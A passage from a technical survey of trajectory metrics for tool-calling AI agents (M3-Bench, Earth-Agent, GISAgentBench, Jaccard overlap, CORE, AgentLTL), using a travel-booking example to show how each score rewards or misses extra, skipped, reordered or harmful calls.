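M3-Bench measures timing separately because the assignment ignores it. A step in the benchmark is a set of calls the agent makes together.

Step Coherence measures whether the agent split up calls that share a step in the reference. For a reference step ℓ, let k(ℓ) be the number of different steps in the run that contain its matches. The step scores 1 if k(ℓ) is 0 or 1, and 1/k(ℓ) otherwise. The overall score is the average over reference steps, weighted by the number of matches in each.

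Suppose the first reference step contains two calls, one to search for flights and one to check the policy, and the next two steps contain one call each, to book and then to send the receipt. If the agent makes all four calls one at a time, the first reference step scores 1/2 with two matches, and the other two steps score 1 with one match each. Step Coherence is (2 × 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. The agent loses a quarter of the score, although making the calls separately delays the user by only a second or two.

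Order Consistency measures whether the agent reversed the order of steps. The program takes every pair of matches that are in different steps in both the reference and the run. If Q is the number of such pairs:

Order Consistency = 1 − (number of pairs in the opposite order) / Q

The swapped run, S B C R, has one call per step, which gives six pairs of calls. Only the booking and the policy check are reversed, so the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The formula weights every pair equally, even though the user cares far more about this pair than about most others.

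The benchmark then multiplies both scores by coverage, so that a model can't score well by matching just one easy call. The swapped run has full coverage and stays at 0.83. The skipped-call run, S B R, makes its three calls in the right order but has a coverage of 3/4, so it gets 0.75. Checking the policy too late therefore scores higher than never checking it, whereas the F1 score based on the longest common subsequence ranks the two runs the other way around.

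Order Consistency can miss ordering errors when an agent makes calls at the same time. For example, an agent might search, then check the policy and book in a single step, and then send the receipt. The program leaves out the pair of calls made in the same step, so the run gets a perfect 1 even though the agent booked before it could have read the policy. Merge Purity, another of the benchmark's scores, drops to 0.75 here because one step in the run mixes calls from two reference steps.

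AuditKIT catches the same error but scores each step all or nothing. Its parallel precision is the share of the run's multi-call steps whose matches all come from one reference step. The run's only multi-call step mixes matches from two reference steps, so it scores 0. Parallel recall is the share of multi-call reference steps whose calls the agent made together. The agent that searched and checked the policy separately would get 0, compared with 0.75 for Step Coherence. Arora and colleagues warn that making independent calls one at a time can still be correct.

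GPT-5's published Order Consistency is 0.290. Dividing by its coverage gives 0.46, which would mean that the model put more than half of the comparable pairs in the wrong order, worse than chance. That is hard to believe, and the benchmark may instead score a task as 0 when it has no comparable pairs, for example because the model matched only one call. If so, a low score partly reflects missing calls. Two assignments can also tie when an agent repeats a call, and the step scores may then depend on which one the program returns.

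### Arguments that a plan cannot contain yet

A person who writes a gold trajectory can usually look up what each call should contain, but an agent that writes a plan before acting often can't. For example, it doesn't know the flight number until the search returns, so it may write "book the cheapest flight the policy allows" and leave the number blank. Exact matching against this plan would fail every booking, including the correct one.

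Some benchmarks have a similar problem. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) uses placeholder tokens for parameters that depend on earlier steps and for text that has no single right answer. An agent could put placeholders in its plan too. This is better than leaving the argument out, because an evaluator can check that the agent later supplied a value. But a placeholder accepts any value, so the evaluator can't use it to check whether the flight was the cheapest or complied with the policy.

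An evaluator can handle blanks by comparing only the arguments that the plan states, as AgentEvals' superset mode and AuditKIT's subset rule do. This accepts the correct flight number, but it also accepts a booking for 13 May if the plan never gave a date. A vague plan is therefore easier to follow than a precise one, and here the agent decides how vague to be. The evaluator can reduce this problem by adding details from the user's request, such as the date of 12 May, to the plan's booking step before scoring.

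Another option is to check where a value came from. *RGFC* (2026) looks for each argument's value in the user's query. Text must appear as whole words, regardless of capitalization. A number must appear as a number, and each item in a list must pass separately. This check needs no reference, so it would flag the booking for 13 May even if the plan had no date.

The check can still accept a wrong value or miss a correct one. If the user wrote "fly on 12 May, because I have a meeting on 13 May", a booking for 13 May passes because that date is also in the query. If the agent wrote the correct date as "2026-05-12", the exact check would not find it in the query. *RGFC* also excludes values that can't be compared with the query, such as a stock ticker that the model inferred from a company's name.

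A flight number comes from the search, so it is not in the user's query either. An evaluator could also accept values from the results of earlier calls, but if the search returned flights for several days, "13 May" would be in those results and the wrong booking would pass. A better check would set an allowed source for each argument, with the date coming from the user and the flight number from the search.

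The evaluator could also accept any value that is similar enough to the plan's description. M3-Bench's encoder could compare "the cheapest morning flight to Lisbon" with the agent's call, but it couldn't determine which flight was cheapest and might accept a wrong date. A language model judge could do better given the search results, but much would depend on its instructions. In *HammerBench* (2024), a benchmark for phone assistants, the judge accepts arguments with the same meaning, such as "office" and "Offices", but must reject a call whose number of parameters differs from the reference. A judge with those instructions would reject any call that filled in an argument the plan had omitted.

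For the travel plan, the evaluator could combine these methods. The date would have to equal the one in the user's request, the flight number would have to appear in the search results, and the wording of the receipt would only need to be similar. Someone has to write these rules for every tool, and they could still miss an error. The agent might pass the right date to the booking tool along with the number of a flight that leaves on 13 May. Both values would pass because each has an allowed source. To catch the mistake, the evaluator would have to look up that flight's date in the search results.

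## Partial credit by prefix and by coverage: Earth-Agent and GISAgentBench

Exact match fails both an agent that gets three of four calls right and one that gets none right. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a score between 0 and 1, which means choosing what to count and what to divide it by. Depending on the divisor, an agent can get a perfect score even if it buys an unneeded second ticket or stops halfway.

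### Earth-Agent's prefix score

A prefix score counts the calls that match from the start of the run and stops at the first mismatch. *Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv et al., 2025) uses one to evaluate agents that analyse satellite images and other data about the Earth. Its benchmark, Earth-Bench, has 248 questions and 104 tools. Experts wrote a Python program to solve each question, and the program's function calls (about five on average) became the gold trajectory.

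Feng and colleagues call the score "Tool-Exact-Match". If the reference has m calls and the first ℓ of them match the run, then:

Tool-Exact-Match = ℓ / m

In the extra-call run, S C X B R, the search and the policy check match but the seat upgrade does not, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The booking and the receipt earn nothing because they come after the mismatch. The score therefore depends on when the agent adds the upgrade. It is 0 if the upgrade comes first (X S C B R) and 1, the same as for a run that follows the plan exactly, if it comes last (S C B R X). An agent that sends the receipt and then buys a second ticket (S C B R B) also scores 1.

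Feng and colleagues attribute low Tool-Exact-Match scores to irrelevant steps that the models add, but only steps added before the reference sequence is complete can lower the score. The benchmark separately reports the ratio of calls in the run to calls in the reference. GPT-5 averaged 2.36 when it had to plan for itself, so extra calls were common.

Each question also has a version that instructs the agent which steps to take. With this guidance, all 13 models kept closer to the experts' route, as measured by Tool-Exact-Match, but five of them answered fewer questions correctly. GPT-5's Tool-Exact-Match rose from 45.0 to 46.0, while its share of correct answers fell from 66.0% to 62.4%.

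### An audit and a repair

In *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention*, Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026) used the published Earth-Bench runs to check how often runs with extra calls at the end get a perfect score. The check was part of a wider audit that also covers tied alignments. It included 59 image-based tasks and 26 configurations (13 models, each with and without guidance). Two runs were missing, which left 1,532 combinations of task and configuration.

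In 218 of these (14.2%), the run differed from the reference but received a perfect score. The problem affected 22 of the 26 configurations. A developer would have had trouble noticing it because the benchmark's scoring program cuts each run to the length of the reference before reporting it.

The repair is to divide by the longer of the two lengths. If the run has n calls:

repaired score = ℓ / max(m, n)

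The matching prefix can't be longer than either sequence, so the score is 1 only when the sequences are identical (ℓ = m = n). The run S C B R X now gets 4/5, or 0.8.

The repair reversed the order of only nine of the 325 pairs of configurations, but it changed the leader from DeepSeek-V3.1 with guidance to GPT-4o without it. GPT-4o without guidance stayed first whichever single task Zhang and colleagues removed. On the full benchmark, however, it answered 43.7% of questions correctly, compared with 52.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with guidance. The repaired score measures what it is named for, but it isn't necessarily a better guide to which agent gets the right answer.

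The 14.2% figure is probably high for the benchmark as a whole. When Zhang and colleagues later checked the 203 tasks for which every configuration had a run, they found the problem in 5.7% of cases, although the leader changed there too. They found a similar rate, 15 of 248, in MCPEval, another agent benchmark. MCPEval has a separate pass-or-fail result that already rejects extra calls.

The audit did not examine whether the extra calls did any harm, and the repaired score does not account for harm either. An agent that completes the travel plan and then looks up the weather four times scores 4/8, or 0.5. The agent that stops early, leaving the user without a flight, also scores 0.5.

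Future AGI's *Tool Call Accuracy* divides by the longer length but isn't a prefix score, because it pairs calls wherever they occur in the run. A pair gets one point if the name and arguments match and half a point if only the name does. The booking for 13 May scores 3.5/4, or 0.875, which is higher than the 0.8 for the seat upgrade, even though most users would prefer an upgrade they didn't ask for to a ticket for the wrong day.

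### Dividing by the shorter length

Xu gives a formula for plan adherence with the opposite fault. It compares the run and the plan position by position until the shorter one ends:

stepwise adherence = number of matching positions / min(m, n)

The early stop, S C, has two calls and both match, so it scores 2/2, or 1. An agent that searched for flights and then gave up would also score 1. An agent that wrote the plan itself could get a perfect adherence score by doing only the first step.

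The formula also has Earth-Agent's flaw. It compares only the first four positions of S C B R X and returns 1. A perfect score means only that one sequence is a prefix of the other.

An extra call in the middle lowers the score even when the agent makes all four planned calls in the right order. S C X B R scores 0.5 because the third position has X where the plan has B, and the fourth has B where the plan has R. An extra call shifts every later one, so a harmless lookup before the first step of a 20-step plan could reduce the score to 0.

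Position-by-position comparison works well for substitutions. The run that holds a seat without booking it, S C H R, scores 0.75 because the receipt is still in its expected place. Dividing by the longer length would lower the score of the run that stops early to 0.5, but it would not correct for the shift. A metric can only do that by aligning the two sequences, as edit distance does.

### Coverage in GISAgentBench

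Coverage doesn't depend on position, so an extra call doesn't affect whether later calls match. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang et al., 2026) uses it to score agents that work with geographic information systems (GIS), the software analysts use to process maps and other spatial data. Its 349 tasks come from questions on a forum for GIS professionals. In one, the agent has to calculate how much of the area in and around each New York census tract is parkland. Each task has a correct output file and a reference trajectory, which averages 11.7 calls.

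The program calculates coverage as follows:

1. It converts each tool into one or more "roles", so that two tools that do the same job count as the same operation.
2. It removes calls that only inspect data, along with any of the agent's calls that failed, and reduces each sequence to a set of roles.
3. It drops a role from the requirements if any model solved the task without it or an accepted substitute.
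4. It divides the number of required roles that the agent performed by the total number of required roles.

The six models covered between 68% and 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks. Even so, the two measures had a correlation of 0.99 across models. This is possible because correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, regardless of the line's height or slope. For example, if three models covered 70%, 75% and 80% of operations and solved 10%, 20% and 30% of tasks, the correlation would be exactly 1.

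Success is so much lower than coverage because an agent has to get everything right to solve a task. Suppose a task has five required operations and an agent has an independent 80% chance of performing each one. Its average coverage is 80%, but it performs all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Performing all the required operations may not be enough either. Pothuri and colleagues looked at diagnostic notes on 1,381 failed runs, some of which had more than one problem. A required operation was missing in 28% of the runs, and 18% had the right operations in the wrong order. Another 14% had every operation in a valid order but still produced a wrong file, for reasons not visible in the sequence of tool names.

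In one failed run, the agent had to place a point inside each neighbourhood in the San Francisco Bay Area. It chose the points before converting the map to the required coordinate system, whereas the reference solution chose them after. The agent's points fell inside the right neighbourhoods, so a user might well have accepted them, but they didn't match the points in the answer file. Checking the output can therefore reject an acceptable answer, just as checking the path can.

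Part of the 0.99 correlation is built into the score. The third step gives every successful run a coverage of 1, because any operation the run managed without is no longer required. A model that solves more tasks will therefore have higher average coverage even if its failed runs are no better than another model's. But this does not explain the whole correlation. If the models with the highest and lowest coverage also have the highest and lowest success rates, their failed runs covered about 75% and 64% of the requirements respectively, so the stronger model also got further on the tasks it failed.

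For individual runs, the correlation between coverage and success was only 0.42. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of the variation between runs, so coverage can rank models well even though it predicts poorly whether a particular run succeeded.

The close relationship across models between coverage of the required tools and correct answers may not hold on other benchmarks. In the Earth-Bench results without guidance, the correlation is about 0.7 across the 13 models. One likely reason is that models can guess some of the Earth-Bench answers, whereas they can hardly guess the contents of a map file. Without any tools, the models got about 37% of the questions right. LLaMA-4 covered only 17% of the required tools but answered 45% of the questions correctly.

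Pothuri and colleagues treat coverage as a diagnostic and use the output file to decide whether an agent succeeded. A full trajectory metric would need to define which of a task's valid routes are equivalent. The coverage score also ignores arguments and counts an operation once even if the reference applies it to two map layers.

The same rules would work badly for the travel plan. The flight search and the policy check only look things up, so the second step might well remove both, leaving the booking and the receipt. An agent that skipped the policy check would then get full coverage. Even if the evaluator kept the lookups, the third step would drop the policy check as soon as one agent booked the right flight without it. This makes sense for map processing, where a step that successful agents skip is probably unnecessary, but success without a safeguard doesn't show that the safeguard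 is unnecessary, because an agent can often skip it and still get the result the user asked for.

### Canonical tool sets and Jaccard overlap

Unlike coverage, the Jaccard overlap in Future AGI's unordered mode penalises extra tools as well as missing ones. If precision and coverage ignore repeats, as Jaccard overlap does, the three measures have a simple relationship:

1 / Jaccard = 1 / precision + 1 / coverage − 1

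A run therefore needs both high precision and high coverage to get a high Jaccard score.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, uses this measure to study why an agent sometimes fails at a task it can do. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Lee compares each run with a "canonical tool set", the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs on the task. When scoring a model, Lee leaves out successful runs by models from the same family, so that the model does not get credit for resembling itself or related models.

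Lee compares runs by the same model on the same task, since comparing different models would be misleading if better models both succeed more often and choose more conventional tools. The comparison covers 488 cases in which the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Jaccard overlap was 0.060 higher in the successful runs (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that this difference corresponds to a 5.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of success. After adjusting for run length, the difference in overlap was 0.053.

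Lee argues that departing from the canonical set causes failure because an unusual tool choice, made through random variation, makes further unusual choices more likely. Consistent with this, an off-path call raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would also be off-path. The gap between successful and failed runs was too small to detect in the first half of the run and appeared only later.

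In one example, a model had to create a milestone on GitHub. A successful run and a failed run began with the same five calls. The successful run finished on its sixth call, but the failed run switched to a different way of fetching data and made another 32 off-path calls without writing the required file.

This evidence also fits the opposite explanation, that the agent gets into trouble first and then tries unusual tools to get out of it. For instance, a bad argument might cause an error that leads the agent to look for a workaround. Comparing runs by the same model on the same task doesn't rule this out, and trouble that came first would also produce a gap late in the run. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the canonical set for the GitHub task includes the tools for writing the file and declaring the task done. A run that never writes the file therefore has lower overlap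 partly because it failed.

Lee acknowledges that some unobserved factor could affect both overlap and success. To test this, Lee proposes copying a run when it is 75% complete, steering one copy back towards the canonical tools and letting the other continue. Without such an experiment, the results are fairly good evidence that low overlap is a warning sign, but not that it causes failure. Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest overlap at the 75% point would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points, but this depends on low overlap being a cause of failure.

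A canonical set can also leave out safeguards. If most successful travel agents skip the policy check, the set is S, B and R. An agent that skips the check then gets a Jaccard overlap of 1, while one that runs the check gets 0.75.

### Scores for the seven runs

The table compares tool names only. Coverage and precision use one-to-one pairing, so they count repeats, whereas Jaccard overlap uses distinct tools.

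| Run | Calls | Prefix (Earth-Agent) | Repaired prefix | Stepwise (Xu) | Coverage | Precision | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call | S C X B R | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skipped call | S B R | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Swapped calls | S B C R | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeated call | S C B B R | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
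| Changed argument | S C B R | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Substituted call | S C H R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Early stop | S C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

As with the pass-or-fail rules, the run with the changed argument gets a perfect score on every measure here. If the evaluator also compared arguments, that run would score the same as the one with the substituted call.

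The prefix scores are lowest for the two runs that book before checking the policy, but only because the check comes second in the plan. An agent that skipped the flight search and made the other three calls correctly would score 0, while one that forgot the receipt would score 0.75. Coverage, precision and Jaccard overlap don't penalize the late policy check, and Jaccard overlap doesn't penalize the double booking either.

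Apart from scoring, a prefix comparison can identify the first call that departs from the plan, and software can do this before the call runs. If a user has approved the plan, the software could pause the agent at that point and ask the user. It would catch the seat upgrade and the second ticket before the user paid for them, and it would stop both agents that try to book without checking the policy. It would also catch the hold and, if it compared dates, the booking for 13 May. The early stop would need a separate check because it contains no wrong call. But the software would also interrupt the user for every harmless lookup missing from the agent's plan.

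## Edit distance against a set of correct paths: CORE

Edit distance corrects for the shift that an extra call causes in position-by-position scores. It is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one call. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965, and many papers call it the Levenshtein distance (LD).

### Computing the distance

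A program finds the distance by solving smaller versions of the problem first. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i calls of the run and the first j calls of the plan. If one of the two is empty, the program has to delete or insert every call in the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Otherwise, D(i, j) is the smallest of these three numbers:

- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes the run's i-th call
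- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts the plan's j-th call
- D(i−1, j−1) + s, where s is 0 if the two calls are equal and 1 if they differ

For the run with the seat upgrade, the table looks like this, with the run down the side and the plan along the top:

| | (empty) | S | C | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
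| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the distance between the whole run and the whole plan. It is 1, because deleting X turns the run into the plan. The route with the fewest edits moves diagonally through the table while S and C match, down one row to delete X, and diagonally again for B and R. B and R add nothing to the distance, even though they come one place late.

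The swapped run, S B C R, is at a distance of 2 because exchanging two calls takes two edits (three different pairs of edits would work). The Damerau–Levenshtein distance, a variant, counts an exchange of neighbouring calls as one edit, so checking the policy after booking would add the same distance as forgetting the receipt.

### Two ways to adjust for length

One wrong call matters more in a plan with four calls than in a plan with forty, so evaluators usually adjust the distance for length. Qian, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CostBench*, divide by the length of the longer sequence. Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, use a different formula. With n calls in the run and m in the plan, the two scores are:

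- longer-length score = 1 − LD / max(n, m)
- CORE's score = 1 − 2·LD / (n + m + LD)

Both papers cite a 2007 article by Li and Liu for their formulas, but only CORE's matches the formula that *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* (Fisman, Grogin and Margalit, 2022) attributes to that article. A developer who sees "normalised edit distance" in a paper therefore needs to check which formula it uses.

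The table below compares arguments as well as tool names, as CORE does. By tool name alone, the changed-argument run would score 1.

| Run | Calls | Edits | Longer-length score | CORE's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call | S C X B R | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Skipped call | S B R | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Swapped calls | S B C R | 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Repeated call | S C B B R | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Changed argument | S C B R | 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
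| Substituted call | S C H R | 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Early stop | S C | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

CORE's fraction equals LD divided by (n + m + LD)/2. LD is at least the difference between the two lengths, so this divisor is at least the longer length. It equals the longer length, and the columns agree, when the run only has extra calls or only lacks some. With substitutions or swaps, CORE's divisor is larger, so its score is higher than if LD were divided by the longer length.

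Under both formulas, an agent that buys two tickets scores higher than one that books without checking the policy. Each run is one edit from the plan, and the double booking scores higher only because it makes the run longer, so the edit is a smaller share of it. Neither formula accounts for the consequences of an edit, so a run with a second weather check would score 0.80, the same as a run with a second ticket for £900.

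CORE's formula gives two sequences of equal length a score of 1/3 rather than 0 when they have nothing in common, so an agent can get credit even if all its calls are irrelevant. An agent can also raise its score by adding wrong calls. The early stop, S C, scores 0.50, but S C X X scores 0.60, because both runs are two edits from the correct path and the longer run increases the divisor. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence instead would give both runs 0.50.

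CORE's formula has the advantage of satisfying the triangle inequality, which means that going from one sequence to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Dividing by the longer length breaks this rule. For example, the sequences B C and C B are each at distance 1/3 from C B C but at distance 1 from each other. Fisman and colleagues prove that an older formula, which divides the number of edits by the length of the alignment, satisfies the inequality without either of the odd properties.

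### The trouble with a single correct path

CostBench shows that distance from a single reference may reveal little about whether an agent did its job. The agent has to complete a travel-planning task as cheaply as it can, using some tools that perform one step and others that combine several. The reference is the cheapest path. In the static version of the benchmark with five-step tasks, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave the right answer in 82.94% of cases, yet its average distance from the reference was 71.05% of the maximum. These averages cover only runs that reached the goal, and the distance leaves out invalid calls.

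In a worked example, the cheapest path uses two tools and costs 83.40, while the agent uses three other tools and spends 84.33. The sequences have no call in common, so the normalised distance is 1, the worst possible, although the agent overspent by only about 1%. This score may be reasonable in a test of whether agents find the cheapest path, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a travel agent did what its user wanted.

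### How CORE represents a task

Michelakis and colleagues published CORE in September 2025 to compare an agent's run against several correct paths. They were also concerned that checking only the final state can miss harmful steps. For example, an agent might transfer money to the wrong account and then transfer it back. The final balance would be right, but if the connection had failed between the two transfers, the money would have stayed in the wrong account.

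CORE represents each task as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a list of states and rules for which call leads from one state to the next. For the travel task, suppose the agent may search for flights and check the policy in either order but must do both before booking. The states are "nothing done", "searched", "policy checked", "ready to book", "booked" and "receipt sent". A booking on 12 May leads from "ready to book" to "booked", and no other state has a rule for booking.

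The scoring program reads the run from start to finish and treats each call in one of three ways:

1. If the call leads to a new state, the program keeps it as progress.
2. If the automaton permits the call but the state stays the same, as with a second search, the program deletes the call.
3. If the automaton has no rule for the call in the current state, the program labels the call harmful, keeps it in the sequence and leaves the state unchanged.

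The program then computes the edit-distance score against every path that reaches the end without harmful or unnecessary calls, and takes the highest. CORE calls the result Path Correctness. The travel task has two such paths, S C B R and C S B R, so an agent that reads the policy before searching gets the full score. An agent that checks the weather along the way also gets the full score, provided the automaton permits weather checks. The seat upgrade still lowers the score. Exact matching cannot distinguish between these two kinds of extra call.

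The score depends on how the evaluator defines the states. In CORE's formal definitions, a call that only reads information never changes the state, so the program would delete the policy check from the run and leave it out of the correct paths. The agent that skipped the check would then score 1. This doesn't happen in the paper's examples, because the reference includes a mandatory check as a step. An evaluator who wants to penalize skipping the policy check must likewise treat "policy checked" as a state, even though the check changes nothing in the outside world.

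An optional extension makes the score more lenient. It takes the agent's run, deletes each harmful call or replaces it with a permitted lookup, and adds the repaired sequence to the set of references. The extra-call run scores 0.82 instead of 0.80 when compared with S C C B R, where a second policy check replaces the seat upgrade. The increase reflects how easily an evaluator can repair the run on paper, but the user has still paid for the upgrade.

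### Scores for order and harm

Because distance alone gives little information about order and harm, CORE reports further scores. The first is the average of Path Correctness and a measure of order based on Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of matched calls in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. CORE rescales tau from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], which gives the share of pairs in the right order. M3-Bench's Order Consistency is based on the same share, so the swapped run again gets 0.83. Averaging this with the run's Path Correctness of 0.60 gives 0.72.

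Harmful-Call Rate is the share of the remaining calls that are harmful. Prefix Criticality gives more weight to early harmful calls, on the grounds that early errors can spoil later steps. Number the N remaining calls from k = 0, let h(k) be 1 if call k is harmful and 0 otherwise, and choose a base β between 0 and 1. Then:

Prefix Criticality = 1 − [(1 − β) / (1 − βᴺ)] × Σ h(k)·βᵏ

The score is 1 if no call is harmful and 0 if all of them are. With β = 0.5, each position counts half as much as the one before it. The automaton for the travel task gives these results:

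| Run | Path Correctness | Averaged with order | Prefix Criticality | Harmful calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1 of 5 |
| Skipped call | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 2 of 3 |
| Swapped calls | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 2 of 4 |
| Repeated call | 0.80 | about 0.9 | 0.94 | 1 of 5 |
| Changed argument | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
| Substituted call | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
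| Early stop | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 of 2 |

In several runs, one mistake produces two harmful calls. After a booking for the wrong day, the automaton stays in the state before the correct booking. That state has no rule for sending a receipt, so the receipt call also counts as harmful.

Prefix Criticality is lowest for the two agents that book before checking the policy, as most employers would want. The run that books twice still scores 0.94, the highest of any run with a harmful call, because the second booking comes late. Weighting early mistakes more heavily makes sense for a robot that knocks something over on its way to a task, but a second ticket costs the same whenever the agent buys it.

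The harmful-call scores also don't reflect how serious each call is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses a language model judge to identify violations, then weights them 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. It leaves the resulting safety score out of its overall reliability average because an average can hide rare but catastrophic failures. An evaluator could use similar weights with CORE, so that a second ticket counted for more than a second receipt.

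The early stop has a perfect safety record because an agent that stops acting can't do further harm. It also scores higher than the swapped run once the average includes order, since its two calls are in the right order. The same pattern appears in CORE's published results. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, made only 1.9 calls per task and had the fewest harmful calls. Its Path Correctness was 0.51, compared with 0.46 for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, even though it made the calls needed for the requested response in only 16% of tasks and the larger model did so in 77%.

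### What CORE found

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight models in simulated settings ("worlds") such as a farm, a robot arm and a bank, with about ten tasks in each. They compared Path Correctness with two checks from BFCL. One looks at whether the final state is right, and the other at whether the run contains the minimum calls needed for the requested response. In five of the worlds the results were:

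| World | Right final state | Minimum calls made | Path Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Compliance | 100% | 43.6% | 0.408 |
| Web Browsing | 100% | 57.6% | 0.452 |
| Validation | 100% | 76.7% | 0.705 |
| Agentic Farm | 20.0% | 22.0% | 0.425 |
| Agentic Arm | 22.9% | 2.1% | 0.449 |

The first two rows are the main evidence that a final-state check can miss bad behaviour. In one legal task, the user asked the agent to check whether the terms of service contained a rule against fraud and, if so, to enforce it. The agent enforced the rule without checking. The rule existed, so the final state was correct, but Path Correctness was 0.50.

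The contrast between 100% and 0.41 is weaker evidence than it looks. A lookup task never changes the state, so even an agent that does nothing passes a final-state check. This probably explains some of the 100% in Web Browsing. The check for the minimum calls, which suits such tasks better, had already found many failures in both worlds.

Path Correctness has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure whether agents reach the right final state. It was 0.408 in Legal Compliance, where the agents always reached that state, and 0.425 on the farm, where they did so only a fifth of the time.

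A high score can also hide a dangerous omission. In one robot task, the agent left out the call to open the gripper before picking up a box. It missed one call out of six, so Path Correctness was 0.83 and its average with the order score was 0.92. The harmful-call count of 3 made the danger much clearer.

Michelakis and colleagues tested only small models and leave larger ones to future work. They checked the automaton for every prompt by hand, which would take a lot of work for an agent that receives thousands of different requests. They note that the method needs extending for tasks involving continuous movement or unpredictable surroundings. At least one published example does not follow their formula. They report a Path Correctness of 0.50 for an agent that sends the same message three times instead of once, but the formula gives 0.33.

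### Changing the cost of each edit

Edit distance can give different edits different weights. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) mainly scores runs against formal rules about order and content, but it also uses a weighted edit distance when training a model. A call to the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5 to the distance. A call to the wrong tool adds 1, as does an insertion or a deletion. The reward is exp(−d), where d is the total distance from a gold trajectory. It is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

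In the paper's example, the gold trajectory calls tool_a with x = 1 and then tool_b with y = 2. The model calls tool_a with x = 9, then tool_c, then tool_b with y = 2. The wrong argument adds 0.5 to the edit distance, the extra call to tool_c adds 1 and the last call adds nothing. The total is 1.5, so the reward is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22.

With these penalties, the travel agent that books the wrong day gets a reward of 0.61, the highest of the seven imperfect runs. The runs with an extra, skipped, repeated or substituted call each get 0.37, and the run with swapped calls and the one that stops early each get 0.14. Penalizing a wrong argument less makes sense in Elkoussy and Perez's experiment, where the tools do arithmetic and one early mistake changes the inputs to every later call, but it makes less sense when the argument is the date on a ticket.

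This reward also isn't adjusted for length, so one extra call lowers it as much in a plan of fifty calls as in a plan of three. In long runs, the reward could be so close to 0 that removing a mistake would barely change it. The training examples had at most eight calls, which limits the problem.

The distance made up a quarter of the training reward, rule compliance made up half, and answer correctness made up the other quarter. During training of a 4-billion-parameter model, the average distance reward rose from 0.301 to 0.782. On the full benchmark, the share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The model learned from all three parts together, so these gains can't be attributed to the distance alone.

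An evaluator could go further and weight each edit by its consequences. For the travel agent, an extra weather check might have a weight of 0.1, a missing policy check 3 and an extra booking 5. The double booking would then be much further from the plan than the skipped check. Both normalisations above would need changing, since they assume that no edit has a weight above 1.

Fixed penalties still can't depend on what has already happened. If deleting a booking call always adds 5 to the distance, buying an unnecessary second ticket gets the same penalty as making a first booking without checking the policy. An automaton can treat these cases differently because its rules depend on the current state. Having the automaton identify harmful calls and the evaluator set their penalties would fit the travel plan better than either method alone.

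### How far an agent's runs differ from each other

Language models pick their words partly at random, so an agent can take different routes on two attempts at the same task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this by running six models on each of 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so the differences came from the models.

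Yagubyan compared the sequences of tool names in every pair of runs by the same model on the same task, using edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence. Similarity, which is 1 minus this value, averaged 0.87. The average was 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.79 across all the models on deliberately vague tasks, such as "What should I focus on this week?" Rabanser and colleagues use the same formula as one of their measures of reliability, and *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses it to estimate how uncertain an agent is.

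This variation limits how close an agent's runs can be to a plan on average, because two runs that are far apart can't both be close to the same plan. If a distance satisfies the triangle inequality, an agent's average distance from any fixed plan is at least half the average distance between its runs. An average distance of 0.13 between runs gives a minimum of about 0.065. That minimum is only approximate here, because dividing by the longer length breaks the inequality.

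The floor matters most when comparing agents. If one agent scores 0.85 on a single run of a plan and another scores 0.80, the gap could be chance, and the evaluator should repeat the runs before ranking them. The floor is not a reason to excuse any particular departure from a correct path, because a second ticket costs the user just as much if the agent buys one on only one attempt in ten.

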